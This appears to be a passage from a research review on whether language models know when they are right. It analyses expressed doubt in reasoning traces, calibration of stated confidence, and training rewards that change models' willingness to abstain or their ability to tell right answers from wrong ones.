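Such information may also be available to outsiders. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied logic puzzles using a small model that runs each token through its layers four times. A probe scored attempts from their first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. When one attempt at a puzzle was right and another was wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, though there were only 73 such pairs. A separate language model trained to read the same text did about as well.

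### Predictions about other behaviour

Models' descriptions of their own behaviour also tend to be generic. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how they would act in nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a right answer when a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. Their predictions about AI agents in general correlated with their own behaviour at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did so at 0.35.

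One of the nine tests measured accuracy in different academic subjects. The models had low accuracy in much the same subjects, so only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to any one model. That left little for a model to predict from private self-knowledge.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that the most advanced models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond. These results concern behaviour more than correctness, so they are only indirect evidence about abstention.

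### Whether the advantage grows with reasoning

To find out what extra reasoning adds, researchers would need to measure the self-prediction advantage at several reasoning budgets. They could fix a set of answers, let the model reason about them with a budget of b tokens, and calculate

advantage(b) = AUROC(model, b) − AUROC(outsider, b)

If reasoning gives a model private self-knowledge, its advantage over an outsider should grow with the reasoning budget b. The outsider would need the same record of the model's past results and the same budget. With a smaller budget, it might lose only because it had reasoned less. A second outsider could read the model's reasoning trace, to test whether the information is still private once the model has written it down. The test should also include questions on which the models disagree, and several attempts at each question.

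No published study appears to have run this test in full. Blandfort and Pawar ran a close version for behaviour, turning on low-effort reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two of the three predicted their own behaviour better when they saw the test items, but predictions about AI agents in general improved along with these. Reasoning seems to have helped the models analyse the items without adding to their self-knowledge.

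The closest experiment on correctness is *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025), which used budget forcing to vary how long R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reasoned about 270 questions before giving an answer and a confidence rating. On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy only rose from 51% to 53%. Better answers can't explain much of that gain, so this is good evidence that reasoning improved discrimination between right and wrong answers.

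They also gave the reasoning traces to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, and used its uncertainty about the final answer as a second confidence score. Both scores improved as the traces grew longer. At about 3,400 tokens, the AUROC was 0.851 for the model's own score and 0.841 for GPT-4o-mini's. Once the model had done the reasoning, an outsider could judge the answer from the text almost as well as the model could.

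Podolak and Verma's results don't establish their conclusion that the model has no direct access to its own uncertainty and can report it only after writing out the alternatives. The model's confidence and the outsider's correlated at 0.57, so they often ranked answers differently, and each may contain information that the other lacks. The experiment also had no outsider that reasoned about the questions independently, so it can't show whether the model learned something specific to itself or something about the questions that any model could have worked out.

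## Analysis of reasoning traces

In Podolak and Verma's experiment, an outside model that read a reasoning trace could judge the answer almost as well as the model that wrote it. The text of a trace therefore contains information about whether the answer is right. It is less clear whether phrases of doubt, such as "maybe" and "I'm not sure", carry some of that information. If they are only a habit of style, they should be about as common in traces that end in right answers as in those that end in wrong ones.

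### How doubt relates to accuracy

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, collected 15,282 traces from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The questions came from six benchmarks, three with text only and three with images. GPT-4o labelled each trace for nine behaviours, including planning, self-correction and expressing doubt. For each behaviour b, the researchers calculated a measure they call Behavioral Lift:

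Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

A lift of −10 points means answers are right 10 percentage points less often when the trace contains the behaviour. This is a correlation, so doubt might lead to errors, or a hard question might lead to both.

Reasoning models expressed doubt three to seven times more often than ordinary models. On a set of mathematics problems, for example, doubt appeared in 43.5% of the reasoning models' traces and 8.1% of the ordinary models' responses. The greater length of reasoning traces does not fully explain this difference. Among text responses of similar length, reasoning models still expressed doubt more often, except among the shortest responses. The difference can also appear early in training. In a version of Olmo 3 that had so far learned to reason only by imitating examples, 33.1% of traces contained doubt, compared with 1.0% for its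 ordinary counterpart.

On the text questions, answers were right 51.4% of the time when the trace contained doubt and 65.3% when it did not, a lift of −13.9 points. The lift was −23.2 points for seven frontier models on graduate-level science questions, based only on the part of the response that users can see. Doubt is therefore a sign of error to some extent. But the figure of −13.9 mixes reasoning models with ordinary ones, and the two groups differ:

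| Models | Doubt in traces with right answers | Doubt in traces with wrong answers | Lift | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34.9% | 49.7% | −14.5 points | 0.4 |
| Ordinary | 4.7% | 11.9% | −24.4 points | 0.5 |

The last column, calculated from the two percentage columns, measures how well doubt separates wrong answers from right ones. Reasoning models expressed doubt far more often, but their doubt was no better as a sign of error. Learned hedging would produce this pattern, although the doubt measured here is in the wording of the trace, not in abstention. The comparison is rough because some models have no exact counterpart in the other group.

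Nyandwi and colleagues had two versions of Qwen3-4B attempt 250 mathematics problems eight times each, and compared attempts at the same problem to hold difficulty constant. In the ordinary version, attempts containing doubt were right 9.4 percentage points less often than attempts without it. In the reasoning version, they were right 0.6 points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so doubt did not help identify which attempts had failed.

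Many of the problems could not have shown a difference, because the reasoning version got about 88% of its attempts right, and a problem with all eight answers right contributes a difference of zero whatever the traces contain. But the ordinary version got about 85% right, and its expressed doubt was still informative about accuracy. A larger limitation is that this comparison covers one small model and one subject. A similar test on questions with images found no clear relation between doubt and accuracy in either version of a related model.

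Whether the model revised an earlier step was more informative about its correctness than whether it expressed doubt. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B was right 26.7 percentage points more often when it revised an earlier step than when it attempted the same problem without revising anything.

### A label that depends on the answer

Nyandwi and colleagues say a model shows confidence calibration when the certainty it expresses matches the strength of its reasoning. This behaviour had one of the highest lifts. Text answers were right 99.6% of the time when GPT-4o applied the label and 20.0% when it did not, a lift of 79.6 points. Reasoning models received the label no more often than ordinary ones, and the researchers conclude that training has amplified the wrong behaviours.

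Part of this lift comes from the labelling method, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labelled the traces. A judge given the correct answer will tend to label confident reasoning towards a wrong one as overconfident. It should also credit doubt about a wrong answer as good calibration, but 30.8% of the traces with wrong answers contained doubt and only 0.6% received the calibration label. The label seems to have largely recorded whether the answer was right.

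The researchers reply that GPT-4o rarely applied the label to lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong. The label therefore also reflects the quality of the reasoning, but this doesn't show that the model's expressed certainty would help anyone who had not seen the answer. The label for doubt is less prone to this problem, because a judge can recognise "I'm confused" without knowing whether the answer is right.

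Nyandwi and colleagues also told the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, even when it was fairly confident. On one set of mathematics problems, the share of traces that expressed doubt rose from 55.0% to 97.6%, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. On another set, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 46.3%. The instruction may have disrupted the reasoning in other ways, but expressing more doubt evidently did not make the model more careful.

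### Removing the words or the search

A trace can contain both phrases of doubt and the search that produces doubt, in which the model considers other answers and revisits its steps. The two usually occur together, so counting phrases cannot separate them. Yoon and colleagues, whose main results concerned stated confidence, separated them by editing traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 edit the reasoning traces in two ways. The first edit removed or rephrased expressions such as "I think" and "maybe" and left the rest as close to the original as possible. The second removed the alternatives and backtracking and kept only the steps that supported the final answer. In the invented trace about the Tarnwick footbridge, the first edit would delete "I think" and "I'm not certain" but keep the possible mix-up with the railway station, which the second edit would remove.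 R1-Distill-Qwen then read the edited trace and gave its answer and confidence. The researchers inspected 100 examples and judged more than 90% of the edits satisfactory.

The table also includes one test in which the researchers removed the passage at the end of the trace where the model assesses its own confidence, and another in which they removed the whole trace.

| Removed from the trace | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
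|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Phrases of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| Assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Everything | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the phrases of doubt made the model more overconfident, which worsened its ECE, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. Removing the alternatives and backtracking worsened both measures on TriviaQA. Each edit changed accuracy by no more than about a percentage point, so changes in the answers cannot explain the results. The phrases of doubt seem to lower overall confidence, as learned hedging would, while exploring alternatives and backtracking helps the model judge which answers are right.

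Yoon and colleagues think the model's use of only two confidence levels helped raise its AUROC. Without phrases of doubt, it gave nearly every TriviaQA answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. If it used only those two levels, the reported ECE and AUROC imply that about 62% of its answers received 95% confidence and were right 94% of the time, while the rest received 65% and were right only about 38% of the time. On this reconstruction, the model sorted its answers well but was far too confident about the weaker group. Lowering that group's confidence from 65% to 38% would correct the calibration without changing the AUROC.

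Using two levels does not by itself explain the gain, because the resulting ties normally lower AUROC. The model must have ranked some answers differently without the phrases. The phrases may have made its confidence vary in ways that had little to do with whether the answer was right. GPT-4.1 may also have made the traces clearer while rewriting them.

The evidence about search is weaker on NonambigQA. Removing the alternatives and backtracking lowered AUROC by only 0.021, about as much as it varied when the researchers resampled the questions. Removing the assessment of confidence lowered it by 0.031. A trace containing only support for the final answer still gave a much higher AUROC than no trace at all, so search cannot be the only useful part of the reasoning.

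### Phrases that go with high and low confidence

Phrases of doubt do not always go with low confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* used the traces of seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions to find which words and phrases predict confidence. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option after the words "So, the answer is". They then fitted a regression that gave each phrase a positive weight if it went with higher confidence and a negative weight if it went with lower. A second regression did the same for accuracy.

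In gpt-oss-20b, "maybe" had a weight of +0.52 for confidence and −1.84 for accuracy. Traces that used the word more tended to end in more confident answers that were less often right. In a small version of R1-Distill-Qwen, "options hmm" and "answer wait let" also went with higher confidence. The word "perhaps" went with lower confidence on its own but with higher confidence in the phrase "option perhaps answer". (The researchers removed common words before the analysis, which is why the phrases read oddly.)

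These weights partly reflect the subject of the question. The phrases associated with the lowest confidence included "km upstream" and "pythagorean theorem", which indicate a type of math problem rather than doubt. Similarly, a word such as "maybe" could be common in a type of question that the model happens to be confident about.

To test whether the phrases affect confidence, the researchers told each model to avoid the five with the largest positive weights and, in a separate test, to use them. The table gives the ECE for each condition. For the last column, they told the model to avoid the phrases without telling it that it tended to be overconfident.

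| Model | No instruction | Avoid the phrases | Use the phrases | Avoid, with no mention of overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.169 |
| Nemotron 8B | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 0.404 |
| Phi-4 (reasoning) | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.201 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 0.287 |
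| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 0.196 |

Telling the models to avoid the phrases lowered ECE in six of the seven, but telling them to use the phrases also lowered it in five. The researchers take the first result as evidence that the phrases cause overconfidence. If the phrases were responsible, though, the two instructions should have had opposite effects.

Prompting is a weak test here because it changes more than whether the model uses the phrases. The researchers also told the model that its answers tended to be overconfident when they asked it to avoid the phrases, and that its answers tended to be underconfident when they asked it to use the phrases and decisive language. Without the remark about overconfidence, Nemotron lost nearly all of its improvement and Qwen2.5 lost more than half. Phi-4 mini's accuracy also fell from 66.0% without instructions to 24.5% when it was told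 to use the phrases, so its lower ECE does not mean that it had become more reliable.

The researchers also lowered the probability of the phrases directly while the model was writing, without instructing it to avoid them. A mild penalty reduced ECE in several models and left accuracy largely unchanged. This is better evidence that the wording of a trace affects confidence. Banning the phrases completely did not consistently help and greatly reduced accuracy in some models.

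These results don't show that avoiding the phrases improves self-knowledge. The AUROC of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was 0.502 without instructions and 0.510 when it avoided them, both close to chance. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, AUROC fell from 0.604 to 0.566 even though ECE improved. Nemotron's AUROC rose from 0.517 to 0.637, but the instruction it was given also included a statement that it was overconfident.

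### Doubt after the answer has settled

If doubt in a trace is real, it should be related to whether the model is still undecided. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where three reasoning models settled on an answer. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of its answer. The sentence that raised this probability the most marks what they call the commitment boundary.

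The change was usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the tokens in gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the question set, and often after only 13% to 23% in Gemma 4's. The models kept writing after the boundary. On mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b frequently hedged and rechecked its answer there, but these sentences had almost no effect on the answer.

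The doubt after the boundary mostly concerned right answers, because Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning had raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. This excludes nearly all traces that end in an error. We would expect a learned habit of hedging to produce frequent doubt about right answers. However, the filter also prevents a comparison with traces in which the model had settled on a wrong answer. Hedging would still be informative if it were much more common in those traces.

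A lack of effect on the answer also doesn't prove that the rechecking was empty. When someone adds up a bill a second time and gets the same total, the check changes nothing, but it would have exposed an error in the first total. To test whether the later text could affect the answer, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it, the model kept its answer in only 61% of runs. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 72% and 27%. The later text could therefore change the answer, though much less easily. The second condition was also harsher, because it left the model no intact reasoning from which to recover.

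Before the boundary, the models' indecision was often real. Many traces passed through at least one other answer before reaching the final one. If stopped at that point, the model would have given the other answer with an average probability of 0.69. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Separate attempts at a problem also tended to pass through the same wrong answers, so the changes were not random.

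Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case in *Reasoning Theater* that doubt in a trace can be genuine. They used probes to follow which answer DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b favoured during a trace. On easy questions, the probes could often identify the final answer long before the text revealed it. But backtracking and sudden insights occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed large shifts between answers. Boppana and colleagues conclude that these behaviours track real uncertainty.

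The two studies are compatible. When a model switches answers during a response, it may backtrack both before and after it settles on a final answer. Backtracking would then help identify which questions are difficult for the model, even though a "wait" near the end of the trace would not mean that the model was still undecided.

### Whether stated confidence follows the trace

A model might express real doubt while reasoning but state a confidence that doesn't reflect it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It compared Qwen3-VL-4B with VL-Calibration-4B, a version trained further to state more accurate confidence.

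The researchers searched the traces for signs of hesitation such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL's traces and 57.2% of VL-Calibration's. They then measured the model's confidence in its final answer just before each hesitation and again at the end of that sentence. Confidence changed by no more than 2 percentage points in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 49.0% for VL-Calibration. Neither model tended to become less confident. In one example, Qwen3-VL hesitated six times, gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10.

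A sentence that begins with "wait" may also resolve the doubt it raises. If the model checks a step and finds it correct, there is no reason for its confidence to fall. The test would be more informative if it separated hesitations that led to a correction from those that did not.

Yang and colleagues also replaced parts of the trace with different content and checked whether the probabilities of the confidence ratings changed. When they replaced the reasoning, Qwen3-VL's ratings hardly changed in 18% to 23% of cases, and VL-Calibration's in 34% to 48%. New reasoning therefore usually did affect confidence, although they describe confidence as largely independent of the trace. Confidence depended less on the image description and the answer than on the reasoning. When they replaced the description, VL-Calibration's ratings hardly changed in 82% to 90% of cases.

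In a third test, they hid a growing share of the trace from the model. Its confidence fell slightly as the share rose to 75%, then went up again when they hid the whole trace. The 8-billion-parameter version of VL-Calibration was more confident on average without its reasoning than with it, even though its ECE was only 0.081, which would usually count as good calibration. A model can achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a certain type, without checking its reasoning on the question at hand.

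These results don't contradict Yoon and colleagues' finding that the confidence of larger text models becomes more accurate as they reason, because Qwen3-VL-4B is a small model without special reasoning training.

### Hedging in the final answer

Most users see only the final answer, so its wording matters more to them than the wording of the trace. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) studied how five open models hedge when nobody asks them how sure they are. It used 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one with a key reference missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

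The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers, so a hedge was a meaningful warning. But hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, because most wrong answers had no hedge. By the reported figures, a user who discarded every hedged answer would have rejected about 128 wrong answers and 72 right ones, and still accepted about 390 wrong ones. Accuracy would have risen from about 56% on all answers to 60% on the accepted ones.

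The model's hedges also didn't reliably show when it was guessing. If a question is incomplete because a reference is missing, the model has to guess what it is about. But the model hedged 27.3% of its wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of its wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging in both cases.

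Doubt was about equally informative in the traces that Nyandwi and colleagues studied. Treated as a yes-or-no signal, it had an AUROC of about 0.57 for reasoning models on text questions. The two studies used different models and questions, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but neither figure is evidence that a reader could rely on doubt to find errors.

### Doubt as a sign of difficulty

A defender of the self-knowledge explanation can reply that if models express more doubt on harder questions, the doubt contains some information about correctness, even if it doesn't distinguish between attempts at one question. Nyandwi and colleagues favour this reading. On mathematical questions with images, the share of traces with doubt fell from 66.7% in the smallest reasoning model to 43.7% in the largest, for which the questions were easier. Ordinary models fit this reading less well, because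 their doubt became slightly more common between the same two sizes, rising from 8.3% to 15.3%, even though their accuracy rose from 53.7% to 81.7%.

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) also linked tentative language to errors, finding that words such as "might" and "could" were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers. The paper suggests that these words may be filler that a model writes when it has no clear line of reasoning, or that they may accurately express the model's lower certainty. Word counts cannot distinguish the two explanations, since both would make tentative words more common when the answer is wrong.

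Because expressed doubt carries information about difficulty, a model that declined the questions it expressed the most doubt about would do better than one that abstained at random. This would be self-knowledge only in the weak sense. It also would not show that reasoning training had helped, since when ordinary models expressed doubt, it was at least as informative.

Nyandwi and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem only in mathematics, so factual questions could still give a different result. Researchers could test whether doubt reflects gaps in a particular model's stored knowledge by taking factual questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong, as Ashuach and colleagues did with probes. They could then check whether each model's traces contain more doubt on the questions that only that model gets wrong.

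## Training experiments

The learned-hedging explanation is a claim about training, so researchers can test it by changing what they reward and measuring whether the model's threshold moves, its discrimination improves, or both.

### Why scoring only right answers rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The paper proves that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. If two models are identical except that one abstains when unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses will score higher, although it also makes more errors. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examines use this kind of scoring.

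Reasoning training usually uses a binary reward for correctness. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this treats a lucky guess the same as a confident right answer, and an abstention the same as an error. This could explain why the Tülu models abstained less after the training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) saw a similar drop in models that answer questions with a search engine. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReSearch, a version trained to search with a reward for correct answers, and told both to say "I don't know" if they could not solve a question. Out of 80 questions, the original model declined 15 and answered 33 correctly, while ReSearch declined 3 and answered 41 correctly.

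The training clearly made the model more willing to answer questions and better at answering them. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose slightly, from 51% to 53%. The researchers conclude that the training weakened the model's awareness of its limits, but this is unclear because the comparison doesn't include how the model would have done on the questions it declined.

### Three rewards compared

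Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering one question correctly and a 30% chance on another. Its best response depends on the reward. Credit for correctness alone gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise. A penalty rule might also subtract 1 point for a wrong answer. Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, has the model state its confidence and uses this reward:

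reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence, and the squared term is the Brier score for that answer. The table gives the average reward for each response.

| Reward | Response | 80% chance of being right | 30% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | Answer | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Correctness alone | Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 for errors | Answer | 0.60 | −0.40 |
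| Penalty of 1 for errors | Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness and calibration | Answer with 100% confidence | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Correctness and calibration | Answer with 80% confidence | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Correctness and calibration | Answer with 30% confidence | 0.39 | 0.09 |

With credit for correctness alone, the model should answer both questions. With the penalty, it should answer the first and decline the second. With the calibration reward, it should answer both and state its true chance of being right.

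If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, stating p as its confidence earns an average reward of p². This grows with p, so the model also has an incentive to give the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone would not provide this incentive, because a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

If half of the questions are of each kind, a model that answers everything averages 0.55 when rewarded only for correctness. It gets the same average whether or not it can tell the two kinds apart, so this reward does not encourage self-knowledge. Under the penalty rule, self-knowledge raises the reward, because a model that can identify the harder questions and decline them averages 0.30, compared with 0.10 for answering everything.

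The calibration reward is also higher when a model tells the two kinds of question apart, but most of the available gain doesn't require it. A model that always states 100% confidence gets an average reward of 0.10. Stating 55% on every question raises this to 0.30, with perfect calibration and no discrimination. Telling the two kinds apart adds only another 0.06.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

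Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two passages. They supplied eight passages with each question, but for two-thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the passages needed. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, AUROC | Other sets, ECE |
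|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone had an ECE equal to its error rate, so it apparently stated close to 100% confidence every time. The calibration reward improved both ECE and AUROC, with little effect on accuracy. The gain in AUROC could not have come from lowering confidence equally on every answer.

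The token probabilities of the correctness-trained model's answers already contained some of this information, though. Their AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.69 for confidence stated after calibration training. The new reward may mostly have taught the model to state what its token probabilities already reflected. On the other question sets, the token probabilities reached only 0.60, so the training may have added information there. On HotpotQA, the model can also lower its confidence when it detects that a passage is missing, which is easier than judging what it knows.

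The trained model's confidence was still inconsistent on unfamiliar kinds of question. When it gave different answers on repeated attempts at a question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%, even though only one could be right. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

### Training that moves the threshold

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B, to decline questions they could not answer. A right answer earned 2 points, declining earned 1 and a wrong answer lost 1, so declining scored higher on average when a model's chance of being right was below two-thirds. The models also earned points for correct formatting and for facts in their reasoning traces that an outside knowledge source supported.

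The table shows results before and after training, averaged over five attempts at each of 300 questions per test. The 69% refusal rate is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Test | Questions refused | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SimpleQA | 34% → 49% | 4.9% → 5.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Chinese SimpleQA | 33% → 69% | 10.2% → 8.4% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | SimpleQA | 36% → 57% | 7.5% → 7.3% |
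| Skywork-OR1-7B | Chinese SimpleQA | 35% → 68% | 11.0% → 10.3% |

Refusals rose sharply in all four comparisons, but accuracy on the answered questions hardly changed. Declining extra questions at random would produce the same pattern. If the models had an informative sense of confidence and had started to require more of it before answering, that accuracy should have risen. The figures therefore don't support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. They look more like the strong form of learned hedging, in which a model abstains regardless of its confidence.

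The credit for refusing seems to have caused most of the increase in refusals. When the researchers rewarded R1-Distill-Qwen-7B only for formatting and supported facts, it refused 17.3% of SimpleQA questions in a single run. When they rewarded formatting and the final response, with credit for refusing, it refused 37.3%.

In another experiment, Ren and colleagues penalised refusals as heavily as wrong answers. A guess could then only help, yet refusals rose at first, then fell later in training as wrong answers increased. The researchers attribute the early rise to the penalty for errors, but refusals carried the same penalty. The reward for supported facts may have contributed, if traces that ended in a refusal contained fewer false claims. After training, the model refused 20.3% of SimpleQA questions, the same as before, and its refusal rate on the Chinese version had fallen from 25.7%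 to 8.7%. So a model can become more cautious for a while even when the reward doesn't favour caution, but the change may not last.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a milder incentive: 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. This favours refusing only when the chance of being right is below 10%. One model, MiMo-7B, became cautious before it became more accurate. Its wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, and its right answers increased mainly after that.

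Their models chose which questions to answer much better than Ren and colleagues' did. In one version of the training, the share of SimpleQA questions that Qwen3-4B answered fell from 73.3% to 14.8%, but the share of all questions it got right fell only from 2.7% to 1.8%. Abstaining at random would have cut that share to about 0.5%. By the formulas for d' and the threshold, however, a model whose d' stayed at about 1.5 would give similar results if it became much less willing to answer, so the result doesn't require better discrimination.

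Wang and colleagues also tested whether refusal depends on instructions. During training, half of the prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers left this instruction out of all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

The model had evidently learned to refuse only when told that it could. This may be because reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model produces, so if the model never refused without the instruction, it could never be rewarded for doing so. The result doesn't show that the model had stopped detecting which questions were unanswerable, since it may have detected them and answered anyway.

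### Training on one unanswerable problem

*AbstentionOPSD* comes closest to showing that training can change abstention without changing what a model recognises. It trained Qwen3 models on a single problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem doesn't give the initial rate.

The method uses two copies of the same model. One copy is instructed to abstain if the problem is unanswerable, and its parameters stay fixed. The other gets no instruction and writes 32 responses to the problem. At each token of these responses, training moves the second copy's next-token probabilities closer to the instructed copy's. The researchers repeated this ten times, without telling the model whether the problem had an answer.

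They then tested the models on 744 other problems, 404 of them unanswerable. Qwen3-4B's correct abstentions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, compared with 74.8% from the instruction alone, without training. False abstentions on answerable problems rose from 0% to 3.2%. d' was about 2.9 both before and after training, using the standard correction of counting the zero as half an abstention. The model became much more willing to abstain, but no better at telling unanswerable problems from answerable ones.

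Probes support this reading. The researchers trained them on the original model to tell answerable from unanswerable problems, then applied them unchanged to the trained model. Their average AUROC was 0.957 on the original model and 0.955 on the trained one. This shows that the original signal was still there after training, though the probes might have missed a new signal because they were built for the original model.

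The larger change was in how the model answered once its trace had explicitly identified a gap or inconsistency in an unanswerable problem. The original Qwen3-4B still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of these cases, compared with 4.5% for the trained model.

The missing information in the training problem mattered more than its subject. Training on a version of the payphone problem that included the initial rate left abstention near its original level. Training on short prompts with no mathematics but a similar gap in information raised correct abstention to 76.7% on average. The effect of training on the original payphone problem also carried over to history and graduate-level science.

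Here training strengthened the link between a signal and the model's behaviour, which the middle sense of self-knowledge requires. But the signal concerned a missing premise in the question, so the same training might not help a model recognise that it has forgotten a date. The paper also reports that longer training gradually increased false abstentions on difficult science questions, where the question is complete but the model may lack the knowledge to answer it.

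### Training that improves discrimination

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, aimed to improve self-knowledge itself. They asked models a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. A model earned one point for answering correctly and another if its claim about knowing the answer matched whether it had answered correctly. Without the point for correct answers, a model could have earned full marks by answering every question wrongly and always saying that it did not know.

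The researchers made many copies of each model with small random changes to its parameters, scored every copy, and moved the original towards the changes that scored well. They repeated this over many generations. This method let them reward the match between two separate conversations, which is harder with ordinary training methods.

| Model | Said it knew the answer | Accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
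| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54% → 38% | 43% → 42% | 0.20 → 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18% → 51% | 36% → 51% | 0.29 → 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36% → 68% | 50% → 61% | 0.64 → 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19% → 53% | 47% → 56% | 0.04 → 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15% → 58% | 54% → 56% | 0.20 → 0.89 |

One model became less likely to say it knew the answer and the other four became more likely to, but d' rose in all five. A shift in caution alone would not produce this pattern. Improved accuracy can't fully explain the rise in d' either, because the smallest Qwen model's accuracy fell slightly. When confidence was measured from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", the three Qwen models' AUROC also rose to about 0.75, from 0.601 in the case of the 3B model.

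The improvement partly carried over to a prompt not used in training, which told the model to answer or say "I don't know". After training, the 3B model's choice to answer or abstain matched its knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%. This measure can change with the abstention rate, so it is weaker evidence than d'.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the models had only learned to recognise familiar topics. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about fictional events, then gave it the self-knowledge training on real trivia. On the fictional questions, d' rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model was using its own knowledge.

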